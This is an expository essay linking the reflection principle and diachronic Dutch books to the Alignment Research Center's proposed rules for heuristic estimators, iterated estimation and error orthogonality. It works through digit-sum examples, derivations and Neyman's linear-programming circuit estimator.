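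Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even when their later evidence no longer does, because dropping them would foreseeably make their beliefs less accurate and expose them to simple Dutch books. On that view, a Shangri-La traveller who took the mountain route should remain certain of it, so there would be no drop in confidence to foresee. This reply does not work for the spaghetti case, because the diner has lost the belief itself.

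According to Michael Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find reflection implausible. They are right about the unrestricted principle. But in each of these examples the person expects to lose information, respond wrongly to new information, or lose track of her situation, so none of them shows that someone who expects only to learn can expect her estimate to drift.

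### What the counterexamples have in common

Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that anyone who conditionalizes will satisfy reflection. Jonathan Weisberg (2007) showed that this argument has a gap, because reflection concerns the credences a person thinks she might have in future, which can differ from those she could actually come to have. For example, a diner might wrongly suspect that her drink contains LSQ, a drug that would distort her beliefs. She will in fact update perfectly, but since she is not sure of this, she should not defer to her future self. Weisberg proved that reflection does follow if a person who conditionalizes is also certain that she will do so, and knows her own credences both now and later.

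Briggs proved a similar result, called Qualified Reflection, under slightly weaker assumptions. The person must know her present credences, including the conditional ones, and the things she might learn must form a partition. She must be certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns, and that what she learns will be true. Under these conditions, she knows that her future credence in A will be r exactly when the true piece of evidence is one of those for which her present P(A | Bᵢ) is r. If she groups these pieces together, her credence in A given that one of them is true is

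Σ P(A | Bᵢ) P(Bᵢ) / Σ P(Bᵢ) = r Σ P(Bᵢ) / Σ P(Bᵢ) = r

where each sum runs over the pieces in the group. This is the reflection principle. Briggs derives it from the probability axioms and these assumptions alone, without any bets.

Overlapping evidence, which undermined Good's theorem in the case of the clock, can also make drift certain. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of three cups. If it is under the left cup, an observer learns only that it is not under the right one. If it is under the right cup, she learns only that it is not under the left one. If it is under the middle cup, she learns that it is there. Everything she might learn is true, but if she conditions on just the statement she learns, her credence in "middle" will always rise from 1/3. It will rise to 1/2 if the ball is under the left or right cup and to 1 if it is under the middle one, so her expected later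 credence is 2/3.

The trouble is that "not right" and "middle" can both be true. If the observer knows how the set-up works and can tell what she has learned, her full evidence in the first case is "I learned only that it is not under the right cup". That happens only when the ball is under the left cup, so her credence in "middle" should fall to 0. These fuller statements do form a partition, and her average later credence is 1/3 again. Some philosophers think people cannot always tell what their total evidence is. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow recounts Salow's argument that, on this view, conditionalizing lets people design experiments guaranteed to raise their confidence in whatever they like to believe. Gallow treats that as a reason for those philosophers to want a different update rule.

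*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* shows that General Reflection holds for agents who always know what time it is and never forget anything they knew. The result doesn't cover the diner, who forgets, or Arntzenius's prisoner, who loses track of time.

Nobody meets all these conditions perfectly. Briggs therefore also gives a rule for people who expect to make mistakes:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ is the amount by which the person expects a future credence of r to exceed the credence that her true evidence would support. In an example from Patrick Maher (1992), a magician named Persi is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.95, which is the 0.9 chance that he knows plus the 0.05 chance that he doesn't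 know but guesses correctly. So D₁ is 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should be 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. In the LSQ case, if the drugged belief has no bearing on whether humans can fly, subtracting Dᵣ cancels the drug's whole effect.

Averaging Briggs's formula over all possible values of r gives

expected future credence − present credence = expected value of Dᵣ

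The drift a person expects equals the net error she expects to make. She can therefore be fallible and still expect no drift. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock (1994) imagined "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim. He thinks he is as likely to overrate that support as to underrate it, and by the same amount, so he expects a net error of zero.

The formula can also require people to change their minds now. In an example from Luc Bovens (1995), a scientist at a small university believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. Briggs argues that this prospect is a reason for her to be less confident today, before the contrary evidence arrives. The argument assumes that she expects the evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond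 to it correctly.

### What the Dutch book establishes

The bets against Ruth still guarantee a loss, so anyone who accepts exceptions to reflection has to explain why that loss does not show her to be irrational. Briggs distinguishes incoherence, such as believing both a statement and its negation, from self-doubt, such as suspecting, perhaps rightly, that one has contradictory beliefs. To tell the two apart, Briggs holds the person's bets fixed and checks whether they would lose in every possible world, including worlds where her credences are different. Someone who fails to conditionalize is incoherent because her bets lose in every world, provided she cannot be mistaken about her evidence. Someone who violates reflection only doubts that she will conditionalize, and her bets do not lose in every world.

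This distinction is disputed. *Diachronic Dutch Books* argues that Briggs's test is too strict and classifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. If so, the test cannot justify accepting one Dutch book and rejecting the other. The debate over how well people must know their own minds has also continued, with van Fraassen (2023) responding in *Reflection and conditionalization* to Rescorla's treatment of people with imperfect self-knowledge.

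Huttegger defends reflection by claiming less for the Dutch book argument. On his reading, the guaranteed loss reveals that a person's present credences do not fit with the way she expects to change them, but it does not require her to fix the mismatch by changing her present credences. Ulysses can accept that his credences are mismatched in this way, keep his present opinions, and still have himself tied to the mast. But he cannot violate reflection and also believe that he will form his later opinions rationally. Huttegger likewise treats memory loss as a defect in how someone handles evidence, although she may reasonably put up with it to avoid other drawbacks.

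This seems the best way to save the argument, and it agrees with Briggs that expected drift is a sign of a fault, which may lie in either the present estimate or the expected revision. Other philosophers have tried to build this distinction into the principle. Spohn (2023) restricts it to favourable changes, in which the later self is better informed. In Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the present self should believe what it expects its future self would believe if given any evidence that only the present self has. The future diner would then know about the spaghetti, so her opinion would be worth adopting.

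Huttegger also gives an argument that does not mention betting. Let Y be the estimate of X that someone plans to have later, and suppose she wants the smallest expected squared error. Then

E[(X − Y)²] = E[(X − E[X | Y])²] + E[(E[X | Y] − Y)²]

The two parts add up without a cross term because of what Christiano and colleagues call the projection law, a stronger relative of the law of iterated expectations. The last part is the avoidable error, which is zero only if Y equals E[X | Y], which is reflection for estimates. If Ruth has a credence of 0.8 when she thinks 0.6 is right, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. A credence of 0.6 would reduce it to 0.24. She can make this improvement without more information about the weather, by planning to treat her reaction to the forecast as a sign that rain has a probability of 0.6.

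Neither the betting argument nor the accuracy argument requires the person to say in advance what she might learn. She may be unable to list the possible evidence, or may only be going to think about a subject for a while, yet still have expectations about what her credences will be afterwards. Brian Skyrms called this black-box learning. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, links such cases to ordinary learning by proving that a shift from one set of credences to several possible later ones can be represented as conditioning if and only if a general form of reflection connects them.

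### What an ideal Bayesian already knows

Even if thinking can count as learning, the probability axioms make it difficult to extend the martingale property to calculation. The normalization axiom requires a credence of 1 in every necessary proposition, and mathematical truths are necessary. An ideal Bayesian is therefore logically omniscient, or certain of every logical and mathematical truth before doing any calculation.

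Such a reasoner has nothing to estimate in the square-root example. The sixth digit of √101 is 5 in every possible world, and the sum of the twenty digits is 78. Her estimate starts at 78 and stays there when she conditions on a calculation, because she already knew the result. The law of iterated expectations holds, but it reduces to 78 equals 78. The starting estimate of 90 violates the axioms, even though it seems reasonable to anyone who has not done the calculations.

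Dutch books cannot distinguish reasonable ignorance of this kind from a real mistake. Someone who gives each possible value of the sixth decimal digit of √101 a credence of 1/10 will sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 5. The digit is 5, so she loses $90 in every possible world. This makes her incoherent by the usual standard, although she has only not yet calculated the square root.

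One could add impossible worlds, in which the digit is 7 or 8, and spread credence over them. The finite proof of the law of iterated expectations would still hold, since it needs only the simple logic of dividing A into cases. But somebody would have to decide which false arithmetic to allow, how probable to make it, and which truths the reasoner must still respect. Logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, is one attempt to avoid making these choices by hand.

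The difficulty is greatest when an estimator must estimate its own later output. Once it has calculated the first two digits, 5 and 4, it estimates the sum as 90. That estimate is a mathematical fact, like the sum itself, so an ideal Bayesian would know it in advance. An estimator that has calculated only the first digit does not know it. Christiano and colleagues want such an estimator to expect its next estimate to be 90.5, its present estimate. They named this requirement iterated estimation after the law of iterated expectations, but it does not follow from that law, because G(Y | Π) is not a conditional expectation over possible worlds.

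## The two rules: iterated estimation and error orthogonality

Iterated estimation and error orthogonality are two attempts to formalize the idea that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Christiano and colleagues call this idea the principle of unpredictable errors.

### Iterated estimation

An estimator G satisfies iterated estimation if, for every expression Y and all sets of arguments Π and Π′ with Π′ contained in Π,

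G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In words, suppose the estimator has only the smaller set of arguments and estimates what its estimate of Y would be with the larger set. The result should equal its current estimate of Y.

The inner G(Y | Π) is the number that G would output if run on Y with all the arguments in Π. Because G is an algorithm, we can write this number as a formal expression containing G's code, Y and Π. G can therefore estimate it like any other expression, and the outer G does so using only Π′.

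In the square-root example, let Π′ contain the calculation of the first digit, π₁₀₁, and let Π contain π₁₀₂ as well. The first digit is 5. If the second digit is D, the later estimate will be 5 + D + 18 × 4.5, or 86 + D. The average over the ten possible digits is 90.5, which is the present estimate. The rule also holds after a partial argument. Once a proof has narrowed the first digit to 5, 6, 7 or 8, the estimate is 92. The full calculation of that digit will change the estimate to 90.5, 91.5, 92.5 or 93.5, which average 92.

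The expression G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) has π₁₀₂ written out inside it, so one might object that the outer G could read it and output 90. Christiano and colleagues reply that processing and merging arguments is difficult in general. They want G to do this only for the arguments it is given, and not to predict what it would estimate from others.

The rule applies only when Π′ is part of Π. If Π were empty and Π′ contained π₁₀₁, the estimator would have moved from 90 to 90.5, and the equation would require it to estimate its earlier answer as 90.5 instead of 90.

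When the two sets are the same, the rule combines with linearity to give the simplest version of the principle:

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0

By the estimator's own calculation, its present error is zero on average. If that average were anything else, the estimator could add it to its estimate.

### What iterated estimation misses

An estimator can have no expected drift and still update badly on new information. Let D be the first digit in the sum, before anyone has calculated it. Suppose that, when given D, an estimator changes its estimate of the sum by c × (D − 4.5), where c is a constant. As before, the correct value of c is 1.

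An estimator with c = 0 commits a form of the gambler's fallacy. After a high first digit, it lowers its estimate of the other nineteen by the first digit's excess over 4.5, so the total doesn't move. An estimator with c = 2 makes the opposite mistake by treating a high digit as a sign that more will follow. D − 4.5 averages zero, so the expected revision is zero for every c, and the estimator satisfies iterated estimation for this sum.

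Some of the errors are better than others, though. A random digit has a variance of 8.25, because its square averages 28.5 and the square of its mean is 20.25. The error is the true sum minus the estimate. If the digits are independent, the four responses compare as follows.

| c | Expected revision | Covariance of the error with D | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.25 | 165 |
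| 1 | 0 | 0 | 156.75 |
| 2 | 0 | −8.25 | 165 |
| 3 | 0 | −16.5 | 189.75 |

With c = 2, a correct calculation doesn't make the estimate any more accurate. With c = 3, the estimate would be more accurate if the estimator ignored the first digit and stayed at 90. This is because, as the covariances show, when c is above 1 a high first digit is a sign that the new estimate is too high, and the estimator already has that digit. Iterated estimation requires the error to average zero overall, but it allows the error to be predictable from information the estimator already has.

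### Error orthogonality

The second rule does ask this. An estimator satisfies error orthogonality if, for all expressions X and Y and all sets of arguments Π, Π₁ and Π₂ with Π₁ and Π₂ both contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y from the full set of arguments Π. The second is an estimate of any quantity X from the arguments in Π₁. Under the rule, the estimate of their product given Π₂ should be zero. Π₁ and Π₂ can be any subsets of Π.

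The rule uses a product because it is about correlation. Christiano and colleagues define the subjective covariance of two quantities A and B, given arguments Π₂, as

G(AB | Π₂) − G(A | Π₂) · G(B | Π₂)

This is the usual formula for covariance with G in place of the expectation. If A is the error in the estimate of Y, linearity and iterated estimation make G(A | Π₂) zero. Only the first term remains, and it is zero by error orthogonality.

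If the covariance were not zero, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X and a constant to keep the average right. For example, with c = 2, subtracting D − 4.5 gives the correct response. This correction uses only information the estimator already has, so the estimate should already include it.

### Four cases

The 2024 paper tests the definition on four choices of the argument sets. Y is still the sum of the twenty digits, and X is now the first digit, whose value is 5. The first two choices meet the conditions of the rule, while the last two each violate one condition.

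| Π (estimate of Y) | Π₁ (estimate of X) | Π₂ (outer estimate) | Estimate of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | none | 0 |
| none | none | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 |
| none | π₁₀₁ | none | 8.25 |

When all three sets contain π₁₀₁, the outer G has the first digit, so the second factor is 5. The outer G estimates both Y and G(Y | Π) as 90.5, so the expected error is zero, and so is the product.

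In the second row, the outer G is not given the first digit, so its estimate has to cover every value D that digit might take. For each D, the estimate of Y is D + 85.5, and its error is the sum of the other nineteen digits minus 85.5. The best estimate of that error is zero whatever D is, so the best estimate of D times the error is also zero.

The third row breaks the condition on Π₂, because the outer G has an argument that the estimate of Y lacked. The outer G estimates Y at 90.5 and is also given the earlier estimates, 90 for Y and 4.5 for X, so the result is (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. A reasonable estimator should give this answer, since someone who has learned more can often see an error in an earlier estimate.

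The fourth row breaks the condition on Π₁ because the estimate of Y, 90, uses no digits, while the estimate of X uses the first digit. Christiano and colleagues say only that the result is positive, but we can calculate it. The error, Y − 90, is the sum of D − 4.5 and the deviation of the other nineteen digits from 85.5. The second part is independent of D, so it adds nothing to the product on average. The first part contributes the average of (D − 4.5) × D, which is 28.5 − 20.25 = 8.25, the variance of a digit.

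The estimator with c = 0 also produced a covariance of 8.25, which was a flaw because the estimator had the first digit and did not use it. Here the covariance does not indicate a flaw in the estimate of 90, because that estimate was made without the digit.

### The projection law

Error orthogonality takes its form from the projection law for conditional expectations. Let H be some body of information and H′ a part of it, and let X and Y be random quantities whose squares have finite averages. Then

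E[(Y − E[Y | H]) · E[X | H] | H′] = 0

To see why, suppose someone has all of H. For them, E[X | H] is a known number, so they can move it outside the expectation. That leaves the expected error of their own best estimate of Y, which is zero. The product therefore averages zero whatever H contains. Someone who has only H′ averages over the possible contents of H, so they also get zero.

The name comes from geometry. One can treat random quantities as vectors, with E[XY] as the dot product. The quantities that H determines then form a flat subspace, like the floor of a room, and Y may be a point above it. The best estimate, E[Y | H], is the point on the floor directly below Y. The error runs straight up from there to Y, so it is orthogonal (at right angles) to everything on the floor, including E[X | H]. If the estimate were anywhere else on the floor, the error would be slanted, and moving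 the estimate toward the point below Y would make the error shorter.

For conditional expectations, this law is a theorem. The proof does not carry over to G, because its first step moves a known number outside the expectation. The corresponding property for an estimator, with Π′ contained in Π, would be

G(G(X | Π′) · Y | Π) = G(X | Π′) · G(Y | Π)

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), discusses this property, called pulling out known factors, along with iterated estimation. It studies heuristic estimators for boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Pulling out known factors is an additional requirement that the six requirements of 2022 do not provide.

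The second step of the proof can also fail. Suppose the estimate of the product from the full set Π is zero. By iterated estimation, the estimate of the product from Π₂ should equal the estimate, also from Π₂, of that full-set estimate. But the estimator receives the full-set estimate as a long expression containing its own code, and may not estimate its value as zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore have to state error orthogonality as a separate requirement.

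### Why the second rule does not imply the first

Setting X = 1 in the projection law gives the law of iterated expectations. It looks as if the same step should turn error orthogonality into iterated estimation. With X = 1, the second rule says

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(1 | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

If we could replace G(1 | Π₁) with 1, linearity would give G(G(Y | Π) | Π₂) = G(Y | Π₂), which is iterated estimation.

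The value of G(1 | Π₁) is indeed 1, because an estimator has to get constants right. But that rule covers only constants written out as numbers, while "G(1 | Π₁)" is a program together with its input, and an estimator may not treat it as the number 1. The replacement needs a further assumption, that for every expression Z,

G(Z · G(1 | Π₁) | Π₂) = G(Z | Π₂)

Linearity and correct constants do not guarantee this. An argument in Π₂ proving that the program returns 1 could fill the gap, since linearity and respect for proofs can force provably equal expressions to have equal estimates. The gap is therefore a technicality that any sensible estimator should be able to close. The failure in the other direction is more serious. The estimates with c = 2 and c = 3 have no expected drift, but they use new information incorrectly.

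### Why more arguments should reduce the expected error

Under a few assumptions, an estimator that satisfies error orthogonality never expects additional arguments to increase its squared error. The 2024 paper does not state this consequence explicitly.

Let Π′ be contained in Π. Write g₀ for the earlier estimate, G(Y | Π′), and g₁ for the later one, G(Y | Π). The claim is that

G((Y − g₁)² | Π′) ≤ G((Y − g₀)² | Π′)

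The derivation assumes linearity, error orthogonality and respect for proofs. It also assumes that Π′ already contains arguments made from two elementary proofs, one that squares are never negative and one of the algebraic identity below. These arguments have to apply to expressions in general, because g₀ and g₁ have Π′ and Π written out inside them, and an argument specifically about g₀ and g₁ would have to refer to a set that contains it. This assumption is slightly stronger than respect for proofs as the 2022 requirements state it, which provides an argument for one expression at a time.

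The earlier error, Y − g₀, is the sum of the later error, Y − g₁, and the revision, g₁ − g₀. Squaring both sides gives

(Y − g₀)² = (Y − g₁)² + (g₁ − g₀)² + 2(Y − g₁)g₁ − 2(Y − g₁)g₀

Because the identity is among the arguments, G must give both sides the same estimate, and by linearity it can estimate the right-hand side term by term.

Each of the last two terms contains the later error multiplied by an estimate of Y, made from Π in one case and from Π′ in the other. Both sets lie within Π, so error orthogonality makes both terms zero. This leaves

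G((Y − g₀)² | Π′) = G((Y − g₁)² | Π′) + G((g₁ − g₀)² | Π′)

The last term is the estimate of a square, so it cannot be negative, and the claim follows.

The equation also gives the expected improvement, which equals the expected square of the revision. The more the estimator expects an argument to change its estimate, the more it expects the argument to improve its accuracy. The derivation does not use iterated estimation. The result is similar to Good's theorem on free evidence, with squared error in place of utility.

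"Expected" here means estimated by G itself, not averaged over a distribution of problems. The result allows the improvement to be zero, and it still holds if the estimator satisfies error orthogonality only by treating expressions that contain its own code as a special case. The Alignment Research Center describes the two rules as mainly "soundness" conditions, which keep estimates consistent with one another. They do not ensure that an estimator makes much use of the arguments it receives.

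### When an estimator gives a negative estimate for a square

One of ARC's own methods, cumulant propagation, can give a negative estimate for a square. Christiano and colleagues described the method in 2022. It works through a calculation step by step, keeping track of averages, covariances and more complex relationships among the intermediate values, and treats any relationship it has not tracked as zero. It satisfies all the 2022 requirements except respect for proofs.

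Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but the method has not tracked the covariance of X and Z. To estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², the method multiplies out the square. The squared terms contribute 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, the two known covariances contribute −3.6 each, and the missing one counts as zero. The estimate is therefore −1.2, even though the average of a square can't be negative.

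If (X − 2Y + Z) were the difference between a later and an earlier estimate, the estimator would expect further arguments to increase its squared error. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since X and Z are each closely related to Y. This raises the total to 0.42. However, Christiano and colleagues do not know how to make such guesses efficiently for more complex relationships. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would discard the information behind it, and a simple version of this fix would violate linearity.

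### Expected error and actual error in the digit example

With no digits known, the expected squared error is 20 × 8.25 = 165. With one digit known, nineteen remain uncertain and it falls to 19 × 8.25 = 156.75. The difference, 8.25, equals the expected squared revision, which matches the derivation. But the actual error rises from 12 to 12.5, because the estimate moves from 90 to 90.5 and the true sum is 78.

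| Digits known | Expected squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 144 |
| 1 | 156.75 | 156.25 |
| 2 | 148.5 | 144 |
| 8 | 99 | 1 |
| 16 | 33 | 144 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The expected error falls with every digit, while the actual error goes up and down. The largest mismatch in the table is at sixteen digits. The last four digits are 3, 0, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, while the estimate uses 18 for their sum. Four random digits add up to 6 or less only about 2% of the time, so this was unlikely but not extraordinary.

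The derivation also works if Π replaces Π′ as the standpoint for the outer estimates, so the estimator still rates the first revision as an improvement after making it. Given the first digit, it puts the expected squared error at 156.75 for the new estimate of 90.5 and at 157 for the old estimate of 90, although 90 is closer to the truth.

### Why no rule can guarantee improvement

The 2022 paper gives an even simpler example of a correct argument that makes an estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be either +1 or −1, with no evidence about which. The estimate of each is 0, and so is the estimate of their sum. Then we find a proof that A = 1, and the estimate of the sum rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2.

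With A equal to 1, there are four possibilities for B and C.

| B | C | True sum | Error before the proof | Error after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The proof improves the estimate in three cases and harms it in the fourth. The average squared error falls from 3 to 2.

A cleverer estimator could not avoid the fourth case without giving up the other three. The proof about A is the same in all four, so the new estimate must be the same too. Any estimate below 0 increases the error if the true sum is 3, and any estimate above 0 increases it if the true sum is −1, so only an estimate of 0 never increases the error. An estimator that guaranteed never to increase the error would therefore have to ignore a valid proof.

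### Arguments chosen to mislead

Someone who chooses arguments for their effect on the estimate can do much more harm than in that example, where nobody chose the proof that way. Nine of the twenty square-root digits are 5 or more, and together they add up to 60. Supplying correct calculations of only those nine gives an estimate of 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, which is 31.5 too high. Supplying correct calculations of only the other eleven, which add up to 18, gives 58.5, which is 19.5 too low.

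If the nine digits were picked without regard to their values, the expected squared error would be 11 × 8.25 = 90.75. After the misleading selection of high digits, the actual squared error is about 992. Error orthogonality does not prevent this, because the expected improvement is an average over the values the digits might have had. That average no longer applies when someone chooses which digits to reveal after looking at their values.

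Letting two opponents take turns does not solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues consider an infinite sum in which each term is 2 with probability 1/3 or −1 with probability 2/3, multiplied by a weight that slowly shrinks along the series. The terms average zero, and the true sum is almost certainly finite. On each turn, one opponent reveals a positive term and the other reveals a negative one. Positive terms are rarer, so the first opponent has to take them from further along the series, where the weights are smaller. But the weights shrink too slowly to offset the larger size of the positive terms, so the estimate grows without limit.

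Correcting for a biased selection of arguments requires reasoning about who chose them and why. For example, if we knew that someone had picked an argument to push the estimate as high as possible, we could infer that they had found nothing stronger. G can't do this, because it takes a set of arguments as input without any assumption about where they came from. Christiano and colleagues still regard its output as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

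## Whether the two rules exclude any bad estimator

Both rules use an estimator to assess its own errors. The outer G in each equation is the same algorithm as the inner G, so a flaw in the algorithm can distort the assessment as well as the estimate. Most objections to the rules start from this, and Christiano and colleagues raise the main ones themselves.

### Satisfying the rules by special-casing

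An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating expressions of the form G(Y | Π) as a special case. It would check whether Π contains all of its current arguments, Π′, and if so, return G(Y | Π′). The equation would then hold for every Y, however badly the estimator handles new arguments. A similar check could recognise the products in error orthogonality and return 0. Christiano and colleagues think an estimator could plausibly satisfy both rules "by fiat" in this way. They want the rules to follow from how the estimator treats expressions in general.

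They compare the trick to one that a proof verifier could use. The verifier V takes a statement x and a purported proof π, and outputs 1 if π proves x and 0 otherwise. The statement "If V(x, π) = 1, then x" always has a proof. If V accepts π, then π proves x, and the statement follows. If V rejects π, a record of V's calculation proves that V(x, π) = 0, so the "if" part is false and the statement is true. V could therefore recognise statements of this form and accept them automatically, but it should instead check the proof as it would check any other.

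Linearity and respect for proofs may make the trick harder because they require estimates of different expressions to be consistent. For example, if an argument proves that G(Y | Π) equals some other expression Z, their estimates must agree, so the automatic answer for G(Y | Π) has to match the ordinary answer for Z. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the two new rules exclude any estimators that already satisfy linearity and respect for proofs, or whether a trivial modification would make all such estimators satisfy the new rules too.

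They expect the same difficulties with pulling out known factors, the property that lets an estimator with the arguments Π treat G(X | Π′) as a known number when Π′ is part of Π. This property would be useful because, together with linearity and iterated estimation, it gives error orthogonality whenever Π₂ is the full set Π, as in the first step of the projection law's proof. Recognising the estimator's own code also seems less like cheating here. An estimator that has the first two square-root digits can run itself on the first digit alone and replace G(Y | π₁₀₁) with 90.5, which is the true output. Under iterated estimation, an estimator that has only the first digit has to replace G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) with 90.5, although the true output is 90.

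### No fixed answer for any simple expression

The second objection is that the rules are hard to use in designing an estimator. Linearity gives a designer a definite requirement, such as that the estimate of X + X be twice the estimate of X. But even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation or error orthogonality involves an expression containing the whole code of G, so it is little help to a designer who has not yet written that code.

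The rules therefore do not determine the first estimate of the square-root sum. They even allow the estimator that assumes unknown digits average 7, because it does not predict that its estimate will fall from 140.

| Digits known | Estimate | Next estimate, as the estimator expects it | Next estimate, if digits average 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 140 | 140 | 137.5 |
| √101 | 138 | 138 | 135.5 |
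| √101 and √102 | 135 | 135 | 132.5 |

If the estimator treats the digits as independent draws from some distribution with an average of 7, it satisfies error orthogonality for this sum too. Each new digit changes the estimate by its difference from 7, and under this assumption the remaining error is unrelated to the digits already seen. Similarly, the law of iterated expectations holds for a Bayesian reasoner whatever her starting probabilities, even absurd ones, so she cannot use it to discover that they are wrong.

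### An estimator that never updates

An estimator that returns 0 for every expression, whatever the arguments, never drifts. It satisfies both rules because both sides of each equation are 0. It also meets five of the six requirements from 2022, failing only the requirement to get constants right. Its estimates are linear, and irrelevant or repeated arguments don't change them. The estimate of a product is the product of the estimates, since 0 × 0 = 0. The estimator also respects proofs, because respecting a proof that Y is at least 0 only requires the estimate of Y to be at least 0.

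A less absurd version gets constants right but estimates every digit at 4.5 forever, so its estimate of the sum stays at 90. Given an expression for one of its own later estimates of the sum, it can correctly return 90, so it satisfies iterated estimation for the sum without any false special case. It also satisfies error orthogonality. Because all its estimates are fixed numbers, it can take the estimate of X out of the product as a constant, which leaves an expected error of zero.

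Respect for proofs excludes this second estimator, with help from linearity and the rule on constants. Let D be the first digit, and suppose an argument in Π comes from a proof that D is at least 5. This is the same as a proof that D − 5 is at least 0, so

G(D | Π) − 5 = G(D − 5 | Π) ≥ 0

The estimate of D has to rise from 4.5 to at least 5. With a second proof, that D is at most 5, the estimate has to be exactly 5. Once there are proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate of the sum has to be 78. This argument fails for the estimator that always returns 0 only because that estimator also estimates the constant 5 as 0.

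But respect for proofs only requires an estimator to learn from proofs. If all it has is a proof that D lies between 5 and 8, it may give any estimate in that range, even though 6.5 is the sensible one. An estimator could also ignore every argument that falls short of proving a bound. In the twin-prime example, the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime doubles the reasonable estimate. It does not prove any bound on the number of twin primes, so an estimator could respect proofs and leave its estimate unchanged.

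This gap matches the distinction the Alignment Research Center (ARC) draws between soundness and completeness. A proof verifier is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. It is complete if it accepts a proof of every statement that follows from the axioms. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless, much like an estimator that never moves. The two rules mainly concern soundness. Respect for proofs goes some way towards completeness, because it guarantees that every proof of a bound has a corresponding argument that the estimator will take into account. ARC hoped that multiaccuracy, which tests errors over a distribution of problems, would do the same for a wider range of arguments.

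### A circuit estimator that uninformative arguments can sway

Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* presents a working estimator for boolean circuits that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. A circuit takes a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1. The estimator estimates the circuit's acceptance probability, the fraction of inputs that produce a 1. Here, linearity means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates for two simpler circuits, one with a chosen input bit fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1.

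The algorithm first collects every valid proof of a linear constraint, such as a proof that one circuit accepts at least as often as another. It adds the constraints that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different input bits fixed. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find probabilities that satisfy all the constraints. A solution always exists because the true probabilities satisfy all of the constraints. Finally, the algorithm extends the solution to the circuit in question, which may not appear in any of the proofs. The running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

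The linear-programming estimator can do well if it receives useful proofs. In one experiment, Neyman generated ten thousand random logical formulas with ten variables and five clauses, each clause joining three conditions with "or". On average, such a formula is true for (7/8)⁵, or about 51%, of inputs. Neyman started from that average and added one correction for each variable, based on where the formula negates it. The resulting estimates explained 78% of the variance in the true fractions. The estimator gives the same estimates if it receives proofs of the average and of the figures used to calculate the corrections.

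Its weakness is that the proofs usually leave many possible solutions, and the algorithm picks one somewhat arbitrarily. A natural improvement is to take the centre of the region of possible solutions, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows that this creates another problem. Suppose the estimator is given only that the acceptance probabilities of three circuits lie between 0 and 1. The centre gives a sensible estimate of 1/2 for each. We then add a fourth circuit that accepts an input exactly when the other three all accept it. Its acceptance probability cannot exceed any of theirs and must be at least their sum minus 2. These bounds hold for any three circuits, so they contain no information about these three, yet adding them raises the estimate for each original circuit from 1/2 to 0.56.

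Including the fourth circuit raises the centre because the fourth probability has a wider range when the first three are higher. If the first three are all 1/3, the fourth can be anything from 0 to 1/3, and if they are all 2/3, it can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Higher values for the first three therefore take up more of the region once the fourth circuit is included.

Iterated estimation should prevent this kind of revision. The new facts are certain to be true, so anyone who knows the algorithm can predict the rise of 0.06. If a programmer adds the special case, the estimator returns 1/2 when given an expression for its later estimate, so the equation holds. But it still moves to 14/25 when given the facts about the fourth circuit. The comparison with a proof verifier understates the problem, because V's shortcut would accept only true statements, while this special case hides a mistake.

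The programmer could instead try to build the rule into the linear program by adding a constraint that the later estimate of Y equals Y. This forces the two estimates to agree, but the true values usually violate it. For example, the later estimate of the square-root sum might be 90.5 when the sum is 78. The original proof that a solution exists relies on the true values meeting every constraint, so it no longer works. The modification may still be possible, but it is less trivial than it looks.

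Another obvious improvement would seem to be forbidding probabilities below 0 or above 1, which the linear-programming estimator sometimes returns. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* proves that no polynomial-time estimator can obey this ban along with linearity and respect for proofs, unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal. If they were equal, there would be an efficient way to count the solutions of any logical formula.

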